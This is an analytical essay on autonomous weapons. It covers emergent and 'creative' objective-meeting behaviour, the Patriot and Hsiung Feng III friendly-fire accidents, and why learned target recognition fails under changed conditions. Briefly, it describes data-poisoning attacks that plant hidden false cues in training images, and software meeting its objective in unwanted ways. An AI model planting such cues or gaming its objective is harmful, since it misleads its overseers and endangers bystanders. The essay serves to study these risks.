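Creative behaviour is a solution that scores well on the stated objective but that the designers did not think of, whether or not they would welcome it. The software needs no imagination to find one. A familiar example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI* (2017) noted that when AlphaGo made an unexpected decision, it was hard to understand why. Professional players have since studied such programs' moves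 and adopted many of them, so a move that nobody expected in 2016 may now be ordinary. Whether behaviour counts as creative therefore depends on what people knew at the time.

It also has to meet the objective. A Go program that plays a strange move and loses because of it has made a mistake. In Go, the objective is to win, which is also what the program's makers want. In other tasks, the objective can differ from what people want. A route planner whose only objective is to reduce driving time might send lorries down a narrow lane past a school, which meets the objective but is not what the haulage company wants. Taddeo and colleagues call such outcomes "formally correct (but unwanted)" and argue that they can occur even when nobody has made a mistake in design or development.

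A single trained policy can find a creative route without interacting with any other system, so creative behaviour does not require a swarm. A random swerve is creative only if it happens to score well.

### Foresight and the commander's intent

Anyone deciding whether to approve a weapon can classify its behaviour by whether the people responsible foresaw it and whether it serves the commander's intent. Intent means what the commander wants to happen, which may differ from the objective in the software. Scharre similarly defines failure as an autonomous system no longer behaving as its operator intends. The four cases in this table are invented.

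| | Serves the commander's intent | Goes against the commander's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | A missile weaves on its approach, as its designers planned. | A seeker marks 2 per cent of harmless vehicles as targets, as its testers found. |
| Unforeseen | A missile approaches a warship from behind an island, by a path nobody planned, and hits it. | A drone strikes a combine harvester that scores 0.83 as a launcher truck. |

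A commander who knows the false-alarm rate can act on it, for example by keeping the weapon away from a road full of lorries. The commander has no such chance with the harvester strike, even though the software made the same kind of error by giving a harmless object a high score. The difference is what the testers knew. If they tried the seeker on harvesters and included the results in the 2 per cent, they foresaw errors like this one, though not this particular strike. The figure does not cover harvesters if the testers never thought of them.

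Engineers could easily overlook the path behind the island, because people have less reason to investigate a hit than a miss. But nobody knows why the policy produced that path, and on another coast the same policy might send the missile low over a ferry. The engineers should examine an unexpected success almost as carefully as an unexpected failure.

A behaviour moves from the unforeseen row to the foreseen row once people learn about it. After investigators report the harvester strike, anyone who launches the same drone over farmland at harvest time knows the risk.

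### Unpredictable to the enemy, or to the owner

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page arguing that these weapons are dangerous, describes them as "unpredictable by design" so that they can stay ahead of enemy systems. This doesn't distinguish between behaviour the enemy can't predict and behaviour the weapon's owner can't predict. Designers have good reason to make a weapon's path hard for enemy gunners to anticipate, but no reason to want its choice of target to surprise the commander.

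A missile that makes five turns on its approach, each picked at random from eight that its designers allow, has 8^5, or 32,768, possible paths. The enemy cannot predict which one it will take, and neither can the owner if the missile picks its turns in flight. But the designers can check that every path stays inside a corridor, say 400 metres wide, and ends at the same aim point, so the owner still knows where the missile will not go and what it is meant to hit. If the designers instead store a secret sequence of turns before launch, the owner knows the exact path and the enemy still has to guess.

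A missile can therefore surprise the enemy without surprising its owner. This is harder to achieve when a learned policy controls the weaving, because the policy may have no list of permitted turns for the owner to consult. The owner then has to learn how the missile tends to turn from simulations and test flights. The enemy also has to learn this by observation, but has fewer flights to observe. If North Korea's missile does weave as claimed, how well its own commanders can predict its path depends on whether it uses a stored sequence or a learned policy.

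Weaving can also affect targeting, because the missile views a truck from angles that a straight approach would miss, and its recognition software may score the truck differently from each angle. Engineers who tested the weave and the software separately would not see this effect.

A weapon's behaviour may also surprise its owner but not the enemy. An enemy that captures several drones and flies them over its own territory may come to know more about how the drones behave there than the army that bought them does.

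In the Lieber Institute article, Trusilo calls unpredictability both a vulnerability and a strength, a strength because a swarm of unpredictable drones is harder to defend against. That strength requires only that the enemy cannot predict the drones. By Scharre's definition, an operator controls a system only if they can accurately predict what it will do in its surroundings, including the conditions under which it will fail. The random weave can meet that requirement if the designers have checked its limits. An armed swarm's success rate alone is not enough to meet it, because the operator also needs to know what the drones will never attack.

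### Only a name for ignorance?

An engineer might object that "emergent" and "creative" are flattering names for behaviour the designers failed to predict, because everything a frozen network does follows from its weights and its input. Blanchard and colleagues recall a similar argument in 1960 between the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts. Wiener warned that learning machines could go beyond their makers' understanding. Samuel answered that a machine's apparent intentions came from its programmers, or followed from rules they had given it.

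The objection is partly right. Both definitions depend on what people can easily predict or happened to think of, so a better-informed designer would use the words less often. The words can also serve as excuses: if a company calls a strike on a harvester "emergent", the strike sounds unavoidable, though the company's engineers might have tested for it.

But the official who approves a weapon has to decide with the knowledge available that day. The harvester's score followed inevitably from the weights, but that does not help her if nobody had calculated it. Taddeo and colleagues argue that the same is true of prediction in general, and that what matters is whether people could foresee the outcome when they deployed the system, not whether it followed logically from how the system works.

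She can also use the distinction between emergent and creative behaviour to decide what to investigate. If a weapon's behaviour could be emergent, she needs tests of the complete weapon, because tests of its parts will not reveal the problem. If it could be creative, she should ask how the software's objective differs from what a commander would want, since the software may do exactly what its designers scored it on.

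She can also know that something will go wrong without knowing what. When UNIDIR announced Holland Michel's later study of data problems in military systems, it quoted him as saying that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is too strong, since the Tomahawk's rule-based scene matching also surprised its makers. But failure can be both inevitable and unforeseeable, just as a large city is certain to have fires next year, though nobody knows where.

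Spazian and colleagues think this creates a paradox about responsibility. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a fault they could not specifically have anticipated, yet people may have reason to anticipate harm because all autonomous systems fail. The official can at least ask how much harm a weapon could do before anyone could stop it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. For a single missile that nobody can recall, the damage potential is one warhead landing anywhere within the missile's range.

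## Wrong targets struck by automated weapons without machine learning

Automated weapons killed people by mistake long before any of them used a trained network, and learned targeting should be judged against that record. Two of the best-documented accidents happened in Kuwait in 2003 and Taiwan in 2016. Official investigators in both cases worked out what the automation did and what the people around it expected it to do.

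### A returning jet classified as a missile

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. A battery's radar tracks objects in the air, its computers classify them, and, according to MIT Technology Review, operators see the results as icons on a screen. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's mission was to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radar missiles.

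Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired and killed both men on the jet.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The computer compared an object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. These criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radar missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado also did not answer an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which the computer took into account. This signal is a coded radio question that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

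The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the flight and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches. The airmen therefore had good reason to think they were identifying themselves. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although they could have helped only if that mode still worked on the Tornado despite the fault.

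The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They followed their rules of engagement. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

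The classification software worked as programmed, but its settings were too broad for Iraq and it did not receive the IFF reply it should have. The crew's training gave them little reason to doubt the icon on the screen.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not explain the error, and the full report is classified.

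The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, with about 60 Patriot batteries deployed. The Board pointed out that this made millions of sightings of friendly aircraft possible, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen. Suppose every battery saw every flight once, and each sighting carried a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown:

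41,000 flights × 60 batteries = 2,460,000 sightings

2,460,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 2.5 expected shootdowns

If the errors were independent, the chance of getting through the war without a shootdown would be about 9 per cent. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because no battery could see every flight and the errors were probably not independent.

Patriot targeted two friendly aircraft out of 41,000 flights, a rate that looks excellent. But the Board's account includes only eleven targets, nine missiles and these two aircraft, so 18 per cent of Patriot's targets were friendly. This percentage is so much worse because real targets were extremely rare.

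Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. The Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which would suit such an attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Training was also geared towards missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

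### A practice launch with a live missile

The Hsiung Feng III is a Taiwanese supersonic anti-ship missile. On the morning of 1 July 2016, the crew of the patrol ship Jin Chiang, in port near Kaohsiung, were preparing for an evaluation. The impeachment text from the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of what happened.

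The ship had four missile positions. The crew attached simulators to positions 1 and 2 to practise the launch sequence without firing anything. Positions 3 and 4 held live missiles. Each position also needed a safety connector to complete the firing circuit. The manual barred crews from fitting connectors during missile tests unless they were certain they wanted to fire, but the chief petty officer in charge, Chen Ming-hsiu, believed the evaluators needed to see every missile ready. By the time he tested the circuits, all four positions had connectors.

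Chen left the console in combat mode, told Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun to enter two simulated targets, and went out for five to seven minutes. While alone, Kao began practising the launch sequence. He chose a mode that fires two missiles so that they arrive together, and according to the Control Yuan's investigation report, the system automatically selected missiles 1 and 3. The simulator stopped missile 1, but missile 3 launched at 8.15. Kao pressed "cancel" too late to stop it. About two minutes later, the missile hit a Taiwanese fishing boat near the Penghu Islands, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three crew members.

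The console worked as designed, launching a connected missile when the operator completed the sequence in combat mode. Its screen showed missile 3 as live and ready to launch. But the design made the mistake easier, because crews used combat mode both for real launches and for testing the firing circuit with simulators, and the console started up in whatever mode it had last been in. There was also no launch key to stop Kao, as the defence ministry confirmed when it rejected a former commander's claim that one existed (Liberty Times Net, 2016).

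Kao thought he was rehearsing, and Chen thought he was preparing the ship properly. Chen and a chief petty officer from another ship testified that their crews had connected live missiles at evaluations for three years running, and the evaluators had never corrected them. An older scoring sheet had specified simulators and training mode, but later versions left this out. The navy had also gone nearly six years without issuing a drill manual for the missile on this class of ship.

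A Kaohsiung court later convicted Kao, Chen and the ship's weapons officer of causing death by negligence, and Liberty Times Net reports sentences of 14 months to two years. Most of the fault lay with people and the settings they chose, but the navy accepted that blaming them was not enough. Vice Admiral Mei Chia-shu admitted that the exercise instructions were ambiguous and promised a redesign of the missile system to prevent accidental launches, according to the reporter Chen Wei-han in *MND explains cause of missile incident*.

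How the missile was launched is better explained than why it hit the fishing boat. The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile* says the missile homed in on the boat as it was designed to do. That is plausible for a seeker built to find ships, but the Control Yuan focused on how the missile came to be fired.

### Rules applied in the wrong situation

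In Kuwait and Taiwan, the software applied its rules correctly in a situation that its designers or users had not expected. In Kuwait, Patriot classified a jet as a missile because its flight path matched the criteria and its broken IFF sent no reply. In Taiwan, Kao completed the launch sequence for practice, and the console treated it as an order to fire.

The Tornado's IFF had failed, and the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode performed "very poorly" throughout the war. But the lack of an IFF reply was dangerous only because the classification rules treated it as evidence that an aircraft was a threat.

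Both accidents could have been foreseen from information that some people already had. The IFF problems had shown up in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them. A maintenance card for the Hsiung Feng III warned that fitting connectors to live missiles could set off an unintended action, and allowed this step only in test mode with a supervisor present. But the Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF was silent, and Kao did not notice that missile 3 was live.

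Replacing the rules with a trained network would not have fixed the Tornado's IFF or removed the connectors from the live missiles. A weapon with learned targeting can have all of these problems, as well as any that come from the network.

### Tracing a decision after an accident

Because Patriot's criteria were written down, the RAF's Board could say what was wrong with them. It concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Engineers can test that kind of change by running the Tornado's recorded track through the new criteria to check that it no longer counts as a missile, then running the tracks of Iraqi missiles to check that those still do. They can also see that, with the tighter criteria, Patriot might miss a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

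Taiwan's navy made a similarly clear change on 26 July 2016, when it banned crews from using simulators and safety connectors separately. An inspector can check compliance by seeing whether the simulators and connectors are on the same launcher positions.

Even so, investigators struggled to explain everything. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee says the Tornado inquiry took twelve months, partly because the board was waiting for a study of the IFF and had difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot accidents. Early reports can also be wrong. On the day of the Taiwanese launch, Defense News (2016) quoted an anonymous ministry source who said the sailor at the console had switched it to combat mode, but the Control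 Yuan later found that his supervisor had.

The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor, a British container ship, in the Falklands War shows how much investigators depend on records. Argentine Exocet missiles hit the ship on 25 May 1982. A nearby frigate, HMS Ambuscade, had fired chaff, radar-reflecting material that creates false targets. *Atlantic Conveyor*, a history of the ship, says the missiles "must have" rejected the chaff, searched again and selected the larger of two big ships ahead of them. *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page on HMS Ambuscade's website, says only that the chaff "may have diverted" the attack. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from how the missiles appeared to move. Without a recording of what a seeker received, even someone with a complete copy of its rules could not confirm why it selected the ship. The case is too uncertain to include in the baseline.

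With good records, investigators can also replay an error made by a frozen network. If a network had classified the Tornado, they could change one thing in the track at a time. If adding an IFF reply changed the output to "aircraft", they would know that the missing reply mattered for that track. Without a written condition to look up, they still would not know how much it mattered at a different speed or height.

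A fix would also be harder to check. Developers could retrain the network with the Tornado's track labelled as friendly, but it might then classify that track correctly and still misclassify similar ones. Testers would also have to repeat all the earlier tests, because the old results would not apply to the retrained network.

A more traceable option is to put written rules around the network. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Anyone can read and test a rule that forbids a battery from firing into a corridor, regardless of how the network classifies an object there. The drawback is that an enemy missile might use the same corridor.

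The difference between the two kinds of software matters most when the classification itself is at fault. Classification was not at fault in the Taiwanese launch, and investigators could have found the live missile, the extra connectors and the wrong mode just as easily if the seeker had contained a neural network.

### Whether better recognition would have prevented these strikes

Supporters of learned targeting can fairly argue that some of these weapons needed better recognition. Their best example is the Tornado, which Patriot's computer mistook for a missile using broad criteria. The jet was returning to a friendly air base and following the published procedures for speed and height. A classifier trained on thousands of such flights might have learned to treat that pattern as a sign of a friendly jet.

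The argument that machine learning would have helped is weaker for the fishing boat. A seeker that could distinguish a fishing boat from a warship might have avoided this one, if its designers had also programmed it not to attack fishing boats. But a live missile would still have been flying through waters that people use, with no real target. A simple check that blocked live launches while a simulator was connected might have prevented the accident without machine learning.

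Better target recognition could have made the attack on the Atlantic Conveyor worse for the British. The other large ship ahead of the missiles was the aircraft carrier Hermes. If the usual account is right, a seeker able to recognise a carrier might have homed in on Hermes instead of the container ship, which Argentina would have preferred.

Even for the Tornado, better recognition would have depended on the training data. If most friendly aircraft in the data answered IFF signals, the network could have learned to rely on the reply, much as Patriot's rules did, and made the same mistake when a reply was missing. To guard against this, the developers would first have to anticipate a friendly jet descending towards its base without answering, which Patriot's designers apparently did not. They could then add friendly flights with the replies removed to the training data, and test the network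 on that case.

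## Why learned target recognition fails outside its training conditions

A network that came to rely on IFF replies would be using a correlation between those replies and a label in the training data. All trained classifiers rely on such correlations, and they go wrong when a correlation in the training data doesn't hold where the weapon flies. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

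### How a coincidence becomes a cue

Suppose developers have 200 labelled pictures, 100 of launcher trucks and 100 of lorries. A long tube is visible on 80 of the launchers, and 10 of the lorries carry pipes that look much the same. The photographers happened to find most of the launchers on a desert range and most of the lorries on farmland, so 98 launchers and only 3 lorries stand on sand. Two simple rules would do this well on the training pictures:

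launcher if there is a tube: (80 + 90) ÷ 200 = 85 per cent correct

launcher if there is sand: (98 + 97) ÷ 200 = 97.5 per cent correct

Training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces errors. Treating sand as evidence of a launcher corrects more answers than treating the tube as evidence, so sand can end up with more influence. The only label is "launcher truck", which doesn't specify that the tube is part of the truck and the sand underneath is not.

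If the test pictures come from the same two places as the training pictures, the network will score well on them too. But on a desert road, where everything stands on sand, it could label every lorry a launcher. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the similar example of a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A real network combines many features, most of which have no name, so its developers cannot tell from the weights that it relies on sand.

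### Background in radar images

Some of the best public measurements of this effect come from research on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. An aircraft sends out radar pulses as it flies, and software combines the echoes into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. Much of the research uses MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. Networks now label about 99 per cent of the standard MSTAR test images correctly.

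Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a narrow frame of ground with no vehicle in it. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Another network, given only the vehicle and the ground close to it, scored 98.5 per cent.

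Shaya trained a separate network on the blanked images, so the 73.3 per cent measures how much information the background contains. An ordinary network might ignore that information, but an older study suggests that ordinary networks do use it. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculated how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background each contributed to the correct answer in eight networks trained on complete images. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The background's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. In the network with the highest share, the background contributed more than the vehicle did, yet the network classified 98 per cent of the test images correctly.

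Li and colleagues traced part of the networks' reliance on the background to the contrast between vehicles and the surrounding grass. This contrast varied by vehicle type, and in the same way in the training and test images. They note that the height and water content of vegetation affect how it reflects radar. When they evened out the contrast, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used its texture.

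A newer dataset has the same problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in five kinds of place and split randomly into training and test sets. On that split, a network that Shaya trained on the background alone identified 63.3 per cent of the vehicles, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from a city, a factory area and woodland. Accuracy on complete images fell from 96.8 per cent to 22.8 per cent. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new places to 30.8 per cent, so the background was causing some of the errors there.

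But the background explains only part of that drop. The accuracy of the network that saw just the vehicle and a little ground around it also fell, from 94.7 per cent to 30.8. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings can cast radar shadows over a vehicle and that nearby trees can add echoes. Cropping the picture does not remove these changes to the vehicle's own image.

### Angle and sensor

Liu and colleagues also tested ten recognition methods, changing one condition at a time. The table shows the best result any of the ten achieved.

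| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the direction in which the radar wave vibrates) | 84.6% |
| How steeply the radar looked down | 43.1% |
| Surroundings | 33.6% |
| Which side of the vehicle the radar saw | 29.0% |

The networks had fewer training images in the changed conditions than in the random split, which probably explains some of the losses. It can't explain most of them, because the polarization and steepness tests had training sets of the same size but their results differ by more than 40 percentage points.

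Shaya kept the amount of training data constant and measured how accuracy changed with the steepness of the radar's view. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. As the radar looks down more steeply, a vehicle's shadow gets shorter and different surfaces send back the strongest echoes. Shaya thinks these changes are a plausible cause of the lower accuracy but did not test this.

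The viewing angle itself can lead a network to misidentify a vehicle. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 types of vehicle had training images taken from a steep angle, while 10 types had only shallow ones, 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified the 10 types from the steep angle 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had steep training images. It had apparently learned that a steep view meant one of the 30 types, and it misidentified nearly nine in ten of the other vehicles as one of them. An army that adds steep images of enemy launchers, but not of buses, to its training data could therefore make its system more likely to misidentify buses.

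Infrared cameras record heat, so a lorry's image also depends on how recently it was driven. Its engine is hot when it has just stopped, but after a night parked the lorry may be about as warm as the road. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a network at the Dutch research organisation TNO to find vehicles in thermal images from drones. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how many vehicles it found and how tightly it outlined them. It scored 63.3 on new images from its training datasets, 50.8 on a similar dataset it had not seen, and 25.6 on one that a drone had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. The last dataset differed in height, viewing angle and apparent vehicle size, so the drop cannot be attributed to heat alone. The network only had to find vehicles, not identify their type.

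The best-known military case combines several changes too. In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that had worked well in perfect conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Simpson was more worried that the program had estimated its chance of being right at 90 per cent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

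The public accounts rest on Simpson's remarks and do not give the number of images. They also differ on the target, which HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes as a surface-to-air missile. Nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the failure came from the angle, the sensor or the number of missiles. But the size of the drop is believable, because Shaya and Liu and colleagues have since measured drops as large in experiments that anyone can repeat.

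### Why confidence can stay high

A recognition network computes its confidences from raw scores, one for each label. With two labels, the usual formula is

confidence in "launcher" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

where e is about 2.718 and d is the raw score for "launcher" minus the raw score for "lorry". If d is 0 the confidence is 0.50, if d is 2 it is 0.88, and if d is 4 it is 0.98.

Suppose a long, bright echo raises the "launcher" score, and the launchers in the training images typically give a d of 2. The weapon then flies over a farm trailer loaded with steel pipe, whose echo is twice as strong as any in training. If the score rises in proportion, d is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. The network gives the pipe a higher confidence than it gave the real launchers. The formula compares the evidence for one label with the evidence for the other, and has no term for how far the picture is from the training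 images. Raw scores in a real network do not rise in exact proportion, but they go through the same kind of formula.

Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changed conditions, reports that models often lose calibration when the data change. Their confidences can become too high or too low, by amounts that can vary between classes and parts of a picture. If the 90 per cent confidence in Simpson's case was typical of the individual answers, an operator would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 but got 75, and an attack threshold of 0.8 would have stopped few of those errors.

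Ordinary confidence scores are also poor at identifying objects that belong to no known class. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) tested this by leaving types of ship out of the training data. The networks' confidence scores were "often near random" at separating the unfamiliar ships from the familiar ones. Other measures of uncertainty generally did better, though the results depended on which type was left out.

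Shaya writes that a gap in the training library leads the network to confidently identify one vehicle as another. That fits Simpson's account, but Shaya counted wrong labels in the experiments without recording how confident the network was in them.

### One launcher among 200 vehicles

Even a network that works as well as it did in testing can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Take an area with 200 vehicles, one of which is a launcher. The network detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless vehicles. On average it will flag

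1 × 0.95 = 0.95 launchers

199 × 0.02 = 3.98 harmless vehicles

so the chance that a flagged vehicle is the launcher is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 3.98) ≈ 19 per cent

About four out of five flagged vehicles are harmless because real targets are rare, which is also why Patriot's record looked so different depending on how one counted. If 20 of the 200 vehicles were launchers, as they might be at a missile base, the same network would flag on average 19 launchers and 3.6 harmless vehicles, so 84 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be launchers.

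Now suppose that the weather changes, detection halves to 47.5 per cent and false alarms triple to 6 per cent:

1 × 0.475 = 0.475 launchers

199 × 0.06 = 11.94 harmless vehicles

0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 11.94) ≈ 4 per cent

A drone that dived at the first vehicle it flagged would hit something harmless about 24 times in 25. This would barely show in the network's overall accuracy, which falls only from 98 per cent of the 200 vehicles in the first case to 94 per cent in the second, because nearly all the vehicles are harmless and the network does not flag most of those.

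Published figures for military systems rarely allow this calculation. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Maven may have improved since. A halving of performance in bad weather looks realistic from these figures, but they do not separate missed targets from false alarms or show how common the targets were.

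If only one of 200 vehicles is a launcher, the network can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless vehicle in 4,000 for its flags to be correct 95 per cent of the time. Demonstrating an error rate that low requires thousands of test vehicles.

### When an enemy chooses the picture

All these figures hold only if the harmless vehicles look the way they normally do. An enemy can hide its real launchers and put out decoys that resemble them. If it adds ten decoys to the 200 vehicles, and the network has an even chance of flagging each one, the network will flag five more false targets on average, even though it performs as well as before on ordinary vehicles. The chance that a flagged vehicle is the launcher then falls from 19 per cent to about 10.

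Deception is much older than machine learning, as the chaff in the Falklands shows, but a learned network may also depend on a feature that a person would never check. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), written for the US Air Force, distinguishes two kinds of attack. An attacker may tamper with the training data so that the network learns a false cue, or make small changes to the trained network's input that cause large changes in its output. Some attacks of the second kind need no knowledge of the network's inner workings. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) tried tampering with training data on MSTAR, planting false cues in the background of the images that were chosen to be hard to see.

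It is uncertain how well the subtler attacks would work on a moving weapon, which sees an object from many distances and angles, but ordinary camouflage already works. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate with no published test to support it, but his company sells such systems, so he has little reason to understate what they can do.

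Hiding a launcher makes the attacker miss a target. A false cue can be worse for bystanders, because it may redirect the attack onto something else. An enemy that places decoys beside a village endangers the village, whether or not it means to.

### Scarce data and simulated substitutes

More data would help with many of these failures. In Simpson's case, that would mean training on both angles. Civilian developers routinely collect more data. A company that builds driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians in the rain, but as Defense One points out, it is much harder to get pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Armies have plenty of overhead images but few from other viewpoints, because they had less use for them.

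The labour of collecting and labelling images is an obstacle even when nobody is hiding the vehicles. For *ATRNet-STAR*, eight people spent six months collecting the images, then 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the labels. The vehicles were ordinary cars, buses and trucks, parked where the researchers wanted them.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, a study funded by the French defence ministry, covered ten vehicles from 720 directions and three angles of steepness:

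10 × 720 × 3 = 21,600 images

Including thirty kinds of ground surface, which the team added in a later study, raises the number of combinations to 648,000. Allowing for a dozen positions of each gun turret would raise it to nearly eight million, without counting variations such as open doors or missing fuel tanks. The team concluded that real measurements could never cover all these combinations, and simulated the images instead.

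*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single graphics card produced 648,000 simulated images in less than four hours. Simulated images also come with correct labels, and their makers can vary one thing at a time, such as the ground under a vehicle. Networks trained without that variety were more than four percentage points less accurate.

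A simulator contains only the physics its makers put into it. In the 2025 study, the French team trained networks on images from two simulators, using the same 3D models of the vehicles, and tested them on real MSTAR images. Accuracy was 80.6 per cent with one simulator, 86.4 with the other and 87.9 with both together. The difference between the two simulators came entirely from how each simplified radar reflection. Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99 per cent, but the comparison favours them because they can use the accidental link between vehicle and background. The French team's networks probably could not use that link, because the team had varied the simulated backgrounds at random.

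Good results with simulated data may also depend on favourable conditions. The French team reports that other researchers reached almost 95 per cent on a dataset whose simulated images closely matched the real vehicles, but that the same methods fell to 66 per cent in a slightly harder test. An army will seldom have simulated images that closely match an enemy's latest launcher.

Eker and colleagues tried a different substitute, using software to turn ordinary colour photographs into imitation infrared images. On the low-altitude dataset, the best mixture raised the score from 25.6 to 41.6, while real infrared images from the same source raised it to 52.3. Turning the photographs grey was enough to raise it to 33.7, so a good part of the benefit came from showing the network the right kind of scene. The converted images could not show which engines had been running. The method also needed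 photographs from the place in question, which an army may not have. One version of the software moved some vehicles slightly, so their labels no longer lined up, and the network trained on those images did worse than with no extra data.

When Shaya spread a fixed number of training images over more angles, accuracy at unseen angles did not improve. Adding a distant angle sometimes reduced accuracy, because it used images that would have been more useful at a nearer angle. Varied training data also does not guarantee good performance in all the conditions it covers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a system that developers train on many landscapes but adjust repeatedly after trials in temperate Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images.

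### Several sensors, honest scores and refusal

Another response is to require two sensors to agree before the weapon attacks. Suppose radar and infrared networks each detect 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless vehicles, and their errors are independent. Both will flag about 90 per cent of launchers (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.04 per cent of harmless vehicles (0.02 × 0.02). If one of 200 vehicles is a launcher, a vehicle flagged by both networks has about a 92 per cent chance of being it, compared with 19 per cent when one network is used alone.

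Almost all of that gain depends on the two networks making independent errors. If half of the harmless vehicles that fool the radar also fool the infrared, perhaps because both networks respond to long vehicles with hot engines, the figure is only 31 per cent. A good decoy would be built to fool both. The weapon also misses about 10 per cent of launchers, twice as many as before, and has to carry a second sensor. The developers need matching images from both sensors, which can be hardest to get in the conditions that matter. When Eker and colleagues paired infrared images with colour photographs, most of the pairs they discarded had photographs that were too dark.

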